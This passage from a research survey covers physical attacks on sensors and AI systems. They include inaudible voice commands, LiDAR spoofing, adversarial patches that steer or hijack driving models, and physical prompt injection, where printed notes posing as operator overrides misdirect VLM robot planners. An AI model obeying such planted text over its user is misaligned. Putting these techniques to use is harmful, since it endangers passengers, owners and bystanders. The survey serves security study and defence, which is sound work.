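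Zhang and colleagues tested 16 types of device and seven speech systems, including Apple's Siri, Google Now, Amazon's Alexa, Microsoft's Cortana, Samsung's S Voice and Huawei's HiVoice. They counted an attack as successful only if the system transcribed every word correctly. Nearly every combination of device and system accepted the inaudible commands, but the maximum distance ranged from 2 cm for an iPhone 6 Plus, which responded only to its wake phrase, to 165 cm for an Amazon Echo and 175 cm for an iPhone 4s. The researchers attributed the variation mainly to the audio hardware, because results differed widely even among Apple devices running Siri. An Apple Watch recognised an inaudible command to turn on airplane mode every time against recorded office noise, but only 30% of the time against street noise.

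Siri was supposed to wake only for its owner's voice. When researchers trained it on one synthetic voice and tried 89 others, 35 of them woke it. Siri didn't check who spoke the command that followed.

Turning up the power extends the range, but the loudspeaker then distorts the signal too, which makes the command audible. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SUAD*, cite an attack that reached 7.62 metres by splitting the command between several loudspeakers. In their own attack, a transmitter fixed under a table sends ultrasound through the tabletop to a phone lying on it. Different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds, which smears the command, so the researchers estimated the phone's position from the sound of someone putting it down and shaped the signal to compensate. They also imitated the owner's voice from about five seconds of speech. On six smartphones, the median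 rate of successful activation was above 89.8%.

Samsung has since replaced S Voice with Bixby, and Microsoft has withdrawn Cortana, but changing the speech recogniser doesn't fix the microphone. A better recogniser may even understand a distorted command more reliably. *MetaGuardian* (2025) explains that a filter placed before the amplifier would help, but that built-in microphones are hard to modify because they are usually part of closed, proprietary chips.

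In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) aimed a laser at a microphone's opening and varied its brightness in step with a recorded voice. The microphone produced an electrical signal matching the voice. To find out why, they opened one. Light falling on its chip generated a current, which stopped when they covered the chip with opaque resin. Light falling on the membrane still produced a signal, probably because it made the membrane vibrate.

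The researchers tested 17 devices that used Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant or Facebook's Portal. They counted an attack as successful if the device recognised four different commands three times in a row. From 30 cm away, the laser power required ranged from 0.5 milliwatts for a Google Home speaker to 60 milliwatts for a Samsung Galaxy S9. At 5 milliwatts, the US limit for consumer laser pointers, two smart speakers responded at 110 metres, the full length of the test corridor. At 60 milliwatts, the phones responded from 5 to 10 metres. The researchers aimed a 5-milliwatt beam from a bell tower, through a closed double-glazed window, at a Google Home 75 metres away, and it accepted the command.

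Getting a device to recognize a command is only part of a successful attack, so the researchers also tested what the commands could do. Smart speakers carried out sensitive commands from strangers' voices. One smart lock asked for a PIN but allowed unlimited guesses, so a program that spoke every combination eventually opened the door. The researchers could unlock a Tesla through a linked account but could not start it without the key nearby. These weaknesses were in the products' software, so manufacturers could fix them without changing the microphone.

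In *CommanderSong* (2018), the attack signal is audible but sounds like music. The researchers altered 26 songs to carry 12 commands, such as turning on GPS or making a credit card payment, and tested them on Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser. They also surveyed listeners on whether they noticed the commands. Such a song is an audio adversarial example, which the recogniser transcribes wrongly even though the microphone records it accurately.

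### LiDAR

LiDAR measures distance by firing a laser pulse and timing its echo:

d = c·t / 2

Here c is the speed of light and t is the time until the echo returns. The result is divided by two because the light travels out and back. An echo after 100 nanoseconds therefore means an object 15 metres away. The sensor fires in many directions to build a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of its surroundings. The Velodyne VLP-16, a common research sensor, waits about 667 nanoseconds for each echo, enough for a range of 100 metres.

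The sensor calculates distance from the delay alone, so if an attacker's pulse arrives 33 nanoseconds after the sensor fires, it records a point 5 metres away, even if the attacker is much farther off. The sensor fires in a regular sequence, so an attacker who detects one pulse can time a false echo for a later one. A timing error of one nanosecond moves the false point by 15 cm. Xiao and colleagues leave these attacks out of their classification because the sensor is receiving the type of signal it was built for.

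False pulses can also erase real objects. The attacker fires so rapidly that a pulse lands in nearly every listening period. If the sensor keeps only the strongest return, a bright enough pulse replaces the real echo, and the object's points scatter to false distances. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which an attack replaced nearly all the points across 80 degrees of a sensor's view.

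But the software may not classify a handful of false points as a car. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) first tried simple patterns, such as a false wall, on Baidu's open-source driving system Apollo. None made Apollo detect an obstacle, possibly because the points covered only 8 degrees of the view. They then measured how accurately they could place points and searched within those limits for arrangements that Apollo's neural network would classify as an obstacle. An ordinary optimiser succeeded only 30% of the time because it kept settling on poor solutions. Trying many starting positions raised this to about 75%. The search required full knowledge of the network. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacle made a moving car brake hard and kept a waiting car from leaving a traffic light.

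A year later, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, explained why detectors could mistake 60 points for a nearby car, which should return about 2,000. A car partly hidden behind another returns few points, and detectors learn to recognise it anyway. They hadn't learned that an unobstructed car directly ahead can't return so few. By imitating the points from partly hidden cars, the researchers fooled three detectors about 80% of the time without any knowledge of the models. They also used the 2019 method to make 20 arrangements of points that fooled a newer version of Apollo, but none fooled the other two detectors. Both studies used a real LiDAR to establish which false points an attacker could create, but Sun and colleagues calculated their success rates by adding such points to recorded road scenes.

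Nagata and colleagues attacked a vehicle's estimate of its own position. Many robots track their movement by scan matching, which finds the shift and rotation that best align each point cloud with the previous one. If a false wall appears to move, the calculation can conclude that the robot has moved. The algorithm ignores matches between points that are too far apart, so the wall mustn't jump. With a limit of 1 metre and a scan every tenth of a second, the fastest usable speed is

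1 m / 0.1 s = 10 m/s

In simulation, the position error peaked when the wall moved at 9.8 m/s, and at 4.9 m/s when the researchers halved the limit.

An attack counted as successful if it put the estimated position off by at least 3 metres. A stationary, curved wall did this in 22.8% of simulated trials, and a moving wall with a flat or cornered shape did it in 87.2%. Indoors, with a real sensor and real laser pulses, the moving wall succeeded nearly 100% of the time with three algorithms. Each percentage comes from running the software 100 times on recorded data with different random starting values, not from 100 physical attacks. The attacker must also know the vehicle's route and the sensor's firing pattern, and the method may work poorly on newer sensors that randomise their timing or give each pulse a signature. Researchers had previously measured spoofing on several commercial LiDARs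 and at driving speed.

### Radar, satellite positioning and motion sensors

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the timing of signals and the satellites' reported locations. Civilian GPS signals generally carry no proof of origin, so a stronger counterfeit can take over the receiver and gradually shift the position it calculates. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on robotic vehicles, describes a pen-sized transmitter that cost $223 and worked from 40 metres away.

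Radar also relies on echoes, and a false echo can make it detect an object that isn't there or misplace a real one. Xu and colleagues put the cost of radar spoofing equipment above $1,000. Attacking the ultrasonic sensors that cars use for parking is much cheaper, but it works only from within 5 metres. Accelerometers and gyroscopes can give false readings when exposed to sound at their resonant frequency, and this can bring down a drone. The longest range Xiao and colleagues found for such attacks was 7.7 metres.

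### Which experiments fooled a learned model

| Experiment | False signal | What happened | Did a learned model err? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GhostImage* | Projected light in the lens | Wrong image label | Yes, on a pattern designed for it |
| Ji and colleagues | Ultrasound on a stabiliser | Missed or wrong objects | Yes, on a blurred picture |
| Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues | Low-frequency vibration | Fewer confident detections | Yes, on a distorted picture |
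| He and colleagues | Light scattered by a scratch | Wrong distance | Yes, on a streak designed for it |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ultrasonic speech | Unauthorised command | No, it transcribed the words correctly |
| Sugawara and colleagues | Speech carried by a laser | Unauthorised command | No, it transcribed the words correctly |
| *CommanderSong* | Altered music | Wrong transcription | Yes, on a sound designed for it |
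| Cao and colleagues; Sun and colleagues | False laser echoes | False obstacle | Yes, on a few implausible points |
| Nagata and colleagues | False laser echoes | Wrong position | No, scan matching is a geometric calculation |

The distinction affects what a developer can fix. Training on blurred pictures might make a detector more reliable when a camera shakes, and a detector could learn that a nearby car should return many points. But training a recogniser to transcribe speech more accurately does nothing against an inaudible command, because it already transcribes the words correctly. The developer has to look for traces of how the sound arrived, improve the microphone or require other proof that the owner gave the command.

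### Aim, distance, power and knowledge

Aiming is easy in a laboratory. Sugawara and colleagues steered the laser with motorised mirrors for their power measurements, and in the corridor they turned each device so that its microphone faced the beam. The bell-tower test was more realistic, because the speaker stood upright and wind made the beam wobble, but it still needed a telephoto lens, a geared tripod and a telescope. A moving target is harder to aim at, so Nagata and colleagues' equipment includes a camera and a motorised turntable that can follow a LiDAR as it moves.

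An attack can stop working abruptly as distance increases, which a single figure for maximum range doesn't show. A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands sent by a 60-milliwatt laser at 20 metres, 27 of 40 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres. According to Xiao and colleagues, radiated electromagnetic attacks typically work only within about 10 cm because the attacker has to line up the equipment with a particular component.

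More power extends the range of these attacks, and researchers often stop before a determined attacker would. Sugawara and colleagues closed off a corridor at night to test a 60-milliwatt laser, because the beam could damage eyes. Many devices still responded at 50 metres, the longest distance the corridor allowed. They also bought laser pointers labelled as 5 milliwatts that emitted up to 1 watt. With ultrasound, equipment is more often the limit. Zhang and colleagues' laboratory loudspeaker produced 125 decibels at 10 cm, while their phone-based version worked from 2 cm away, or 27 cm with a small amplifier.

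Xiao and colleagues classify ultrasonic attacks on microphones as black-box, since nearly all microphones have the flaw. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that knowing the device still helps a great deal. An iPhone 4s accepted commands over a wide band of ultrasonic frequencies, but an iPhone 5s accepted them at only a few. Two identical iPhone SEs behaved similarly, so an attacker could buy the same model of phone and practise on it. Cao and colleagues' attack also required the driving software's neural network, which they argued an attacker could obtain by reverse engineering.

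## Laboratory experiments: altered objects on and beside the road

Unlike a laser or loudspeaker, a sticker on a sign needs no power and no one to aim it during the attack. But the camera records the sticker accurately, so the attack works only if the model misreads the image and keeps misreading it as the car approaches.

### Stickers on stop signs

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues showed that a classifier could still mislabel an adversarial image after they had printed it and viewed it through a phone camera. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) credits them with the first such attack in the real world. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, then altered a real stop sign so that a classifier would label it as a 45 mph speed limit. They searched for the pattern δ that minimised

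λ·‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E_i[ J( f( x_i + T_i(M·δ) ), y* ) ]

The mask M confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign, and the first term keeps it small. NPS is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term averages the classifier's error J over many views x_i of the sign, where the error is measured against the attacker's desired label y*. T_i rotates and scales the pattern to match each view. This is expectation over transformation, with photographs of real signs added to the computed views. To decide where to put the stickers, the researchers first let the pattern cover the whole sign, under a penalty that concentrated it in a few places. They then put the mask over those places and made it look like graffiti.

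Black and white stickers on a road sign made a classifier give the label the researchers had chosen in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. But the researchers had built the classifier themselves, and it received only a close crop of the sign, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

A car must locate a sign before it can identify it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran the same photographs and videos through YOLO and Faster R-CNN, two object detectors that do both tasks. The detectors recognised the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues argued that cropping an image closely around a sign removes most of the effect of distance and angle, whereas a detector draws its boxes inaccurately, so the pattern's position within them keeps changing. A detector can also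 use the sign's surroundings to help identify it.

They concluded that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector. Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to fool YOLO, a detector. All these models are now several generations old, but the distinction between a classifier and the system around it still matters.

More recent experiments target detectors directly. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a pedestrian on a road wore a printed A4 sheet on the chest. The detector found the person with more than 90% confidence when the sheet was blank, and not at all when it carried the patch. The researchers also measured how long the person stayed undetected, which matters more for driving than the share of frames in which the detector missed them. *MotionPatch* (2026) develops patches for people who are walking, whereas earlier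 patches assumed a fixed pose. Its method rebuilds real street scenes from photographs and LiDAR data, adds animated pedestrians, and optimises the patch as they move and pass behind objects. The patches also worked in physical tests under varied lighting. In *PhysPatch* (2025), a patch made GPT-4o report a stop sign that wasn't there. These results all concern the output of models, not the behaviour of a complete vehicle.

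### Patterns that change the steering

Lane-centring software estimates where the lane lines run and steers between them. An attacker can move a car sideways by causing small errors in that estimate, in the same direction frame after frame, without making the software mislabel anything. Sato and colleagues did this with patches on the road surface that looked like dirt. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) reports that these patches could make a car leave its lane within a driver's reaction time.

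Other researchers have attacked end-to-end driving models, which turn sensor data directly into steering or a path. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) describes three earlier projects, DeepBillboard, PhysGAN and DeepManeuver, which each searched for a billboard image that could shift the steering over a whole sequence of frames. DeepManeuver ran only in a simulator. UniAda's own attack alters every pixel of a recorded video, which an object beside the road could not do.

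*Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on recorded drives from NAVSIM, a benchmark for planning software. On one recording, the patches mainly made the planners choose paths that would end in a frontal collision, and never sent them off the road or the wrong way. When a single patch had to work across many recordings, one planner, GTRS-Dense, lost at most 3.3% of its driving score. The next frame of a recording is the same whatever the planner does, so these tests can't show whether the car would recover or drift further after a steering attack.

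### How an error reaches the brakes

Many driving systems divide the work among separate modules. Perception detects objects in each frame, and tracking links the detections over time. Prediction estimates where each object will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. An error at any of these steps can fail to carry through to the next. Nguyen and colleagues cite tests by Wang and colleagues in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection had no effect on the full driving system.

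Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, studied this problem across 121 papers on attacks and defences. They drew each attack as a System Error Propagation Graph. Its nodes are the attacker's action, the errors that follow inside the system, and the physical result, such as a collision. Each connection has a condition that must hold for one error to cause the next.

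Most of the conditions concern three properties. Precision is how closely the attacker controls the error, continuity is how reliably it lasts from frame to frame, and distance is how near to the vehicle it appears. The researchers rate each property in coarse steps. For example, an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames rates at most medium for continuity. A tracker can raise that to high because it fills in gaps between detections. An attack on prediction needs high continuity, and causing hard braking or a collision requires an error close to a moving vehicle.

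In their worked example, an attacker spoofs LiDAR to create a false vehicle ahead. In the obvious version of the attack, false laser echoes cause a false detection, which makes the planner apply the brakes. This requires the false vehicle to appear very close, but spoofing is hardest within about 5 metres, where a real vehicle would return far more points than an attacker can add.

In the second route, the attacker creates a false moving vehicle at medium range and maintains it over many frames, so the tracker treats it as a real object with a speed and direction. The prediction module then extends its motion into the future. For example, the false vehicle might be 30 metres ahead in the next lane, moving toward the victim's lane at 1 metre per second, while the victim approaches at 10 metres per second. In three seconds, the victim will cover the 30 metres and the false vehicle will move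 3 metres, roughly the width of a lane. The planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision, even though the attacker has put no false points near the car.

Two experts drew each graph independently and then settled their differences. Fifteen security researchers reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well, and at least 90% judged them correct or largely correct on each of six measures. Only 53% were satisfied with the treatment of uncertainty. The graphs show which conditions an attack has to meet, but not how likely it is to meet them.

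### Sensor fusion as an obstacle

Sensor fusion can stop an error before it even reaches the tracker. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, distinguish two main designs. In early fusion, the system combines raw or lightly processed data, for instance by projecting LiDAR points onto the camera image, and one model interprets the result. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software matches their findings afterwards. It may treat a LiDAR box b_L and a camera box b_C as the same object if

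overlap( project(b_L), b_C ) > τ

where the overlap is the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together, and τ is a threshold.

An attacker who erases a car from the LiDAR data therefore gains little if the camera still detects it. The amount of protection depends on the matching rule. If the system accepts an object that either sensor detects, real objects are hard to hide, but fooling one sensor is enough to make the system brake for an object that isn't there. If both sensors must detect the object, false objects are harder to create but real ones are easier to hide.

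Researchers have seldom tested their attacks against sensor fusion. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed, only 4 had been evaluated with it. The other 55 might still work on a system that uses sensor fusion, but their success rates were measured without it.

An attacker can use the same object to deceive both the camera, which records its appearance, and the LiDAR, whose echoes depend on its shape. In 2021, Cao and colleagues 3D-printed objects designed to go undetected by both. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), these were the first physical objects to fool the two sensors together, and they evaded every fusion-based detector tested. The same survey describes 2024 work by Li and colleagues that used one object against camera, LiDAR and radar. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) reports that a single plausible object degraded both camera-only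 and camera-LiDAR detectors on the nuScenes driving recordings.

The attacker can also deceive only one sensor and make it dominate the result. Hallyburton and colleagues did this in 2022 with false LiDAR points. A camera gives a car's direction much more accurately than its distance, so false points anywhere along the same line of sight can match the image. The frustum attack is named after the wedge of space in which the researchers placed these points. Without knowing the models' internals, they compromised all eight perception algorithms they tested.

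Some systems that combine several sensors fail even when the attack alters only the camera images. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five algorithms and found that moderate changes to these images severely degraded object detection and distance estimates. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) disturbed only the camera images of two end-to-end driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route in the open-source driving simulator CARLA. In the worst case, the driving score fell by 99%. CARLA calculates this score by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, so a car that finishes 80% of the route and hits one vehicle scores 80 × 0.6 = 48. Sahu and colleagues simulated blur, electromagnetic interference and digital false objects rather than anything placed beside the road, but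 the result shows that a model with several sensors may have learned to depend on one of them.

### Attacks on tracking, prediction and planning

Trackers tolerate occasional detection errors. If a detector misses a car in one frame, the tracker continues the car's estimated path and checks later frames for it, so an attacker must fool the detector in many consecutive frames to hide an object. Jia and colleagues exploited this tolerance by shifting an object's detected position in a consistent direction for a few frames, which made the tracker follow a false path.

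Zhang, Luo and colleagues tried a less demanding method on a nuScenes recording. In software, they switched the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker, which handles the two types separately, started a new track for the motorcycle and dropped the car's history. The new track was too short for the prediction module to use, so the system had no forecast for a vehicle it could still detect. Whether a patch on a real car could cause the same switch at the right moment is untested, and the result also depends on the tracker.

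An attacker can mislead the prediction module by driving oddly, without causing a detection error. Zhang and colleagues had earlier computed paths for an attacker's car that made a victim's car mispredict the attacker's next move. Sustaining the error for six frames was substantially harder than causing it in one, and a driver would also have to follow the computed path accurately. *DTP-Attack* (2026) points out that a prediction model outputs a series of coordinates rather than a label, so the attacker also has to decide what counts as an error.

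Lou and colleagues gave the first physical demonstration of an attack that links detection and prediction. They placed objects around a parked car to cause small errors in how LiDAR detected it. The prediction module treated the resulting changes as movement, and the victim vehicle braked hard to give way to the parked car. But Baidu's Apollo can skip prediction for objects that aren't moving fast enough, which would keep the detection error from going any further.

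Apollo has other features like this that make attacks harder. It smooths each object's path before making a prediction, which removes small jumps. When an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings, Apollo uses the neural network that researchers have attacked. Otherwise, it relies mainly on the lanes instead. These rules help with noisy detections and unstable prediction algorithms, but they can also defeat an attack that works on a research pipeline made of separately published models.

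Attacks on planning can succeed even if every earlier module works correctly. Wan and colleagues searched for places where an ordinary object makes a planner brake or detour unnecessarily. The planner receives the object's correct identity and position but responds too conservatively, so better perception wouldn't help. However, the attacker needs a suitable stretch of road, because the effect depends on the map and the planner's rules.

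### Pedestrians acting together

Zhang, Luo and colleagues left end-to-end models out of their analysis because these models have no separate modules for an error to pass through. But a brief error may not change how such a model drives. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested this in the CARLA simulator with SimLingo, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that turns images and an instruction into movements. They tried to use pedestrians' T-shirts to make the car stop as if for a stop sign.

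The shirts showed a red camellia, which resembles a stop sign in colour and shape, with an adversarial pattern hidden in it. The researchers built the pattern using the detector YOLOv5 as a surrogate model. In the simulator, it worked on a signpost and on an unrealistically large pedestrian, but a normal shirt was too small. So they split the picture between two people, positioned so that the halves lined up in the car's camera view. In some runs the pedestrians walked at about the car's speed, which kept the shirts in view for longer. The table gives the number of runs, out of ten, in which the car came to a full stop for a supposed stop sign.

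| Shirts | One person standing | One person walking | Two people standing | Two people walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No picture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary flower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Flower with adversarial pattern | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

With one pedestrian, SimLingo reported stop signs more often than pedestrians, but the car never stopped, so the model-level error did not lead to a system-level one. The car did stop when two people were walking, which fits the idea that an error has to last to affect the car's behavior.

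The evidence for the adversarial pattern is much weaker. Ten runs are too few to distinguish five stops from three, and SimLingo reported about as many stop signs for the ordinary flower as for the altered one (23.0 and 22.3 per run). On YOLOv5, the altered flower had a 32.57% success rate, against 0.66% for the ordinary one, so much of the pattern's effect may not have transferred to SimLingo. The setting also favoured the attack. The researchers had removed a real stop sign from the junction they used, and SimLingo reported stop signs there even with no pedestrians present. SimLingo was also the only one of 27 available driving agents that obeyed stop signs properly.

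### Leading a car to another destination

In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) put a display on the back of an attacker's car driving about 12 metres ahead of the victim car. Unlike a printed shirt, the display can change if the victim doesn't react as planned. Their system, JackZebra, is designed to lead the victim to a different destination without a crash or any obvious misbehaviour.

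The researchers first computed five patches, each meant to make the victim steer sharp left, slight left, straight, slight right or sharp right. They optimised each patch against the most unfavourable backgrounds and navigation signals they could find, so that it wouldn't depend on one scene. During the attack, the software uses a rear-facing camera to measure how far the victim has strayed from the attacker's route, then selects the patch that should steer the victim back. The attacker needs the victim's model or a similar one to compute the patches, but doesn't need to see the victim's outputs or planned route.

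In CARLA, the researchers took 13 ordinary routes and made three alternatives to each, with one to three junctions where the victim had to turn the wrong way. A hijack counted as successful if the victim came within 6 metres of the attacker's destination within 10 minutes. SimLingo and TCP, a smaller driving model, were each hijacked on 34 of the 39 routes. Longer routes were harder, and each model reached the attacker's destination on only 10 of the 13 routes with three junctions. Some failures were simulator crashes, while in others a red light or a narrow road separated the cars. The researchers also tested one route under 14 combinations of weather and light. The attack fell short in three of them, because of heavy rain or a low sun reflecting off the display.

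Patches built on one version of TCP also worked on two variants with a different architecture, where the victim followed 79% to 100% of the attacker's route on four test routes. These models are closely related, so the result is little evidence of whether the attack would work on a different company's car. Sun, Li and colleagues report no runs with a blank screen, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the patches and how much from a tendency to follow the car in front. The victim's steering did change in the intended direction after about three-quarters of patch changes. Both driving models relied mainly on a camera, so the experiments did not test the attack against conflicting data from a second sensor.

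### Small cars on indoor tracks

Sun, Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment indoors with two model cars, using a phone as the display and TCP to drive the victim. They always instructed the victim to go straight. Without a patch, it steered an average of 1.4 degrees right. The left patch changed this to 20.5 degrees left, and the right patch to 13.1 degrees right. With the patch for driving straight, the average error was 5.3 degrees to the left. In a second room, the right patch produced a steering angle of 10.0 degrees and the straight patch 0.2 degrees. These results show that a printed or displayed pattern can steer a physical machine through a real camera. The test had no junctions, traffic or destination, so the evidence for hijacking a whole journey comes from simulation.

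Nguyen and colleagues used small research vehicles too, with a neural network that picks a point on the track to steer towards. Most of their attacks assume that someone has already broken into the vehicle's software. The exception uses a projector to cast false lane lines onto the track. Each run had 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds with the projector on. Over ten runs, the lines changed the steering by an average of 0.27 in the software's own units, compared with 0.72 when the attacker overwrote the steering commands.

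The projected lines hardly affected the processing time or frame rate, so a monitor that checks for an overloaded computer would not detect them. The network had no second sensor, map or tracker to check the camera against, and the cars moved at only 1 to 2 metres per second. Above 3 metres per second, the steering was so unsteady even without an attack that the attack's effects were hard to distinguish.

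## Laboratory experiments: text and objects that misdirect robots

Unlike the networks that steered those model cars, a robot planner built on a VLM can read, so an attacker may only have to write an instruction and leave it where the robot's camera will see it. Researchers have tried this attack, called physical prompt injection, on sorting robots, drones and household robots, often in simulation.

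### From an order to a plan

In the system that Samarakoon and colleagues studied, a camera above a table photographs the baskets and objects on it. Software inserts the user's order into a fixed prompt that tells the VLM it controls a robot arm, then sends the prompt and photograph to the model. The model returns a short record with the item to pick up, the basket to put it in, a list of steps and a brief reason. Control software can then turn the steps into movements. The household planners in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* choose steps from a fixed list of actions, such as grab, place, open, close and cook.

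Some text in the picture should override the user's order, as the wet-paint note near the toy rabbit should have done. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* describes three signs that all tell a car to turn right. One leads it around a roadblock, one belongs to a car park, and the third would send it off a cliff. The pixels don't show who put up a sign or why, so the model has to work out from the context whether to follow the sign or the user's order.

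### Twenty notes on a sorting table

Samarakoon and colleagues used plastic fruit and vegetables. Fruit belonged in the blue basket, vegetables in the green one and everything else in the red one. Each photograph included a printed note on the table just below the baskets. The 20 attack notes were of four kinds, five of each: vague labels, rewritten sorting rules, fake system, operator or safety notices, and contradictions of the user's order. A harmless note wishing the reader a nice day served as a control.

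The researchers photographed every note in three layouts and combined each photograph with three orders. The first order was to put a fruit in the blue basket, the second was to put a banana there, and the third stated the whole sorting rule and asked the robot to begin with a fruit. They tested three models ten times on each combination, for a total of 5,670 trials, of which 5,400 contained an attack. An attack succeeded if the model chose the item and basket that the note was meant to make it choose.

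GPT-4o did so in 27.0% of attack trials, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%. The harmless note never had this effect. The ranges in the table cover the three orders.

| Kind of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten rule | 0–20.0% | 0–38.0% | 0–6.0% |
| False authority | 56.7–80.0% | 62.7–80.0% | 6.0–13.3% |
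| Contradiction | 20.0–40.0% | 22.7–46.7% | 5.3–9.3% |

An attacker would use the most effective note rather than an average one. A note posing as an operator's override succeeded in 80% of trials across the three models, and one forbidding the blue basket succeeded in 67%. The success of other notes depended heavily on the model. One that asked for a carrot instead of a fruit worked every time on Gemini under the first two orders, but never on GPT-4o or Qwen. The failure of the vague labels is less significant than it seems, because none named a colour and a model could only have guessed which basket they referred to.

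The attacks succeeded more often when the robot's order was more detailed. Their success rate rose from 19.2% under the first order to 31.8% under the third on GPT-4o, and from 21.3% to 41.2% on Gemini. The notes with rewritten rules worked only under the third order, apparently because that order contained a rule they could replace.

There is less evidence than the number of trials suggests. The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so the ten repeats of each combination mostly produced the same decision. Each model faced 180 different combinations of note, layout and order, and the layout made little difference. The arm never moved, and every trial used a still photograph with a legible note. A working robot might see the note at an angle, and its controller might reject the plan.

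### Noticing a note and obeying it

Samarakoon and colleagues also searched the models' stated reasons for words that referred to the note. This let them split the success rate into two parts:

success rate ≈ share of notes mentioned × share of mentioned notes obeyed

GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of trials and obeyed 76.7% of the notes it mentioned, so it obeyed the note in 27% of all trials. Gemini mentioned more notes (52.1%) but obeyed a smaller share of them (56.4%), so its overall rate was nearly the same. Qwen was low on both measures, at 24.2% and 20.7%. A developer could not tell from the overall rates alone that GPT-4o and Gemini had different problems. GPT-4o's main weakness was its deference to the notes it mentioned.

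Because the models mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks, the two shares must multiply to roughly the success rate, so the formula isn't an independent finding. Mentioning a note is also an imperfect sign of noticing it. The model gave its reason last, after the item and the basket, and it could have read a note without mentioning it.

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* suggests that this happens. Most of the seven models it tested could find and transcribe more than 80% of the text that the researchers laid over pictures, but many then made plans that ignored it. The seven included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models newer than GPT-4o. In one set of tests without defences, GPT-5 followed 0.0% of the misleading text and 3.7% of the helpful text, such as warnings. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 5.5% and 45.3%, and GPT-4o followed 8.0% and 65.0%. GPT-5 therefore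 seems to have resisted the attacks by ignoring nearly all text in pictures, which would be dangerous in a robot that passes a warning sign. However, the text was white lettering in the corner of a digital image, and GPT-5 might respond differently to a real sign.

### Signs designed by search

Burbano and colleagues, whose printed sign made GPT-4o tell a robot car to drive at an obstacle, got much higher success rates partly because they searched for effective signs. First, a language model proposed short phrases, was told which ones had worked against the target model, and proposed more. This produced a list of ten phrases. An optimiser then tried random combinations of phrase and colours on a set of images, kept the best, and tried mostly similar combinations in the next round.

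They measured what each stage contributed. In the drone-landing task with GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 6.30% of the time with good colours and a poorly chosen phrase, 25.50% with a good phrase in plain colours, and 72.75% when both were optimised. Colours mattered much less in a task where a drone had to find a police car. There, the attack succeeded 86.54% of the time with plain colours and 92.00% with optimised ones.

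The police-car sign was a false label on a civilian car, and the model treated it as evidence that the car belonged to the Santa Cruz police. Real police cars also carry their department's name, so a model that discounted all such lettering would be worse at the task. The distinction between noticing and obeying doesn't fit this case well, because the sign gave the model false information rather than an instruction.

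The models sometimes gave the attacker's chosen command even without a sign, so the success rates need to be compared with that baseline. On new images of road scenes, GPT-4o gave the command 2.08% of the time without a sign and 81.92% with one. InternVL's rate rose from 33.08% to 51.25%, so the sign accounted for only about 18 percentage points. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in examples with GPT-4o, which could help an attacker hide the command from people nearby who read only English.

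Another reason for the high rates is that the driving system left the model to decide what the vehicle should do, so the signs had less to override. In the sorting task, by contrast, the user had already named the right basket. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* makes a similar criticism of earlier work, and in its own tests the text always contradicts an explicit order.

### Where the text stands

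The position of a sign can matter as much as its wording. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* describes a search for places that are likely to draw the model's attention without looking odd to people. Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, searched over the position and orientation of a whole object, such as a whiteboard with writing on it. They scored each placement as

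score = success − 0.3 × implausibility

where success is 1 if the target model is misled and 0 if it isn't, and implausibility runs from 0 to 1. A second model judged whether the object looked natural, for example whether it was floating or badly lit.

In three virtual settings, GPT-5 helped choose the placements and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the target. Along a robot's route, a single suggested placement misled the target 32.5% of the time, and the full search misled it 61.5% of the time. The researchers then put objects with writing on them in a real office, a home and a suburban neighbourhood. The attack succeeded on 55.8% of images with GPT-4o-mini and 52.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of the 216 images were copies with added blur, cropping or changed brightness, so there were fewer than 216 separate photographs.

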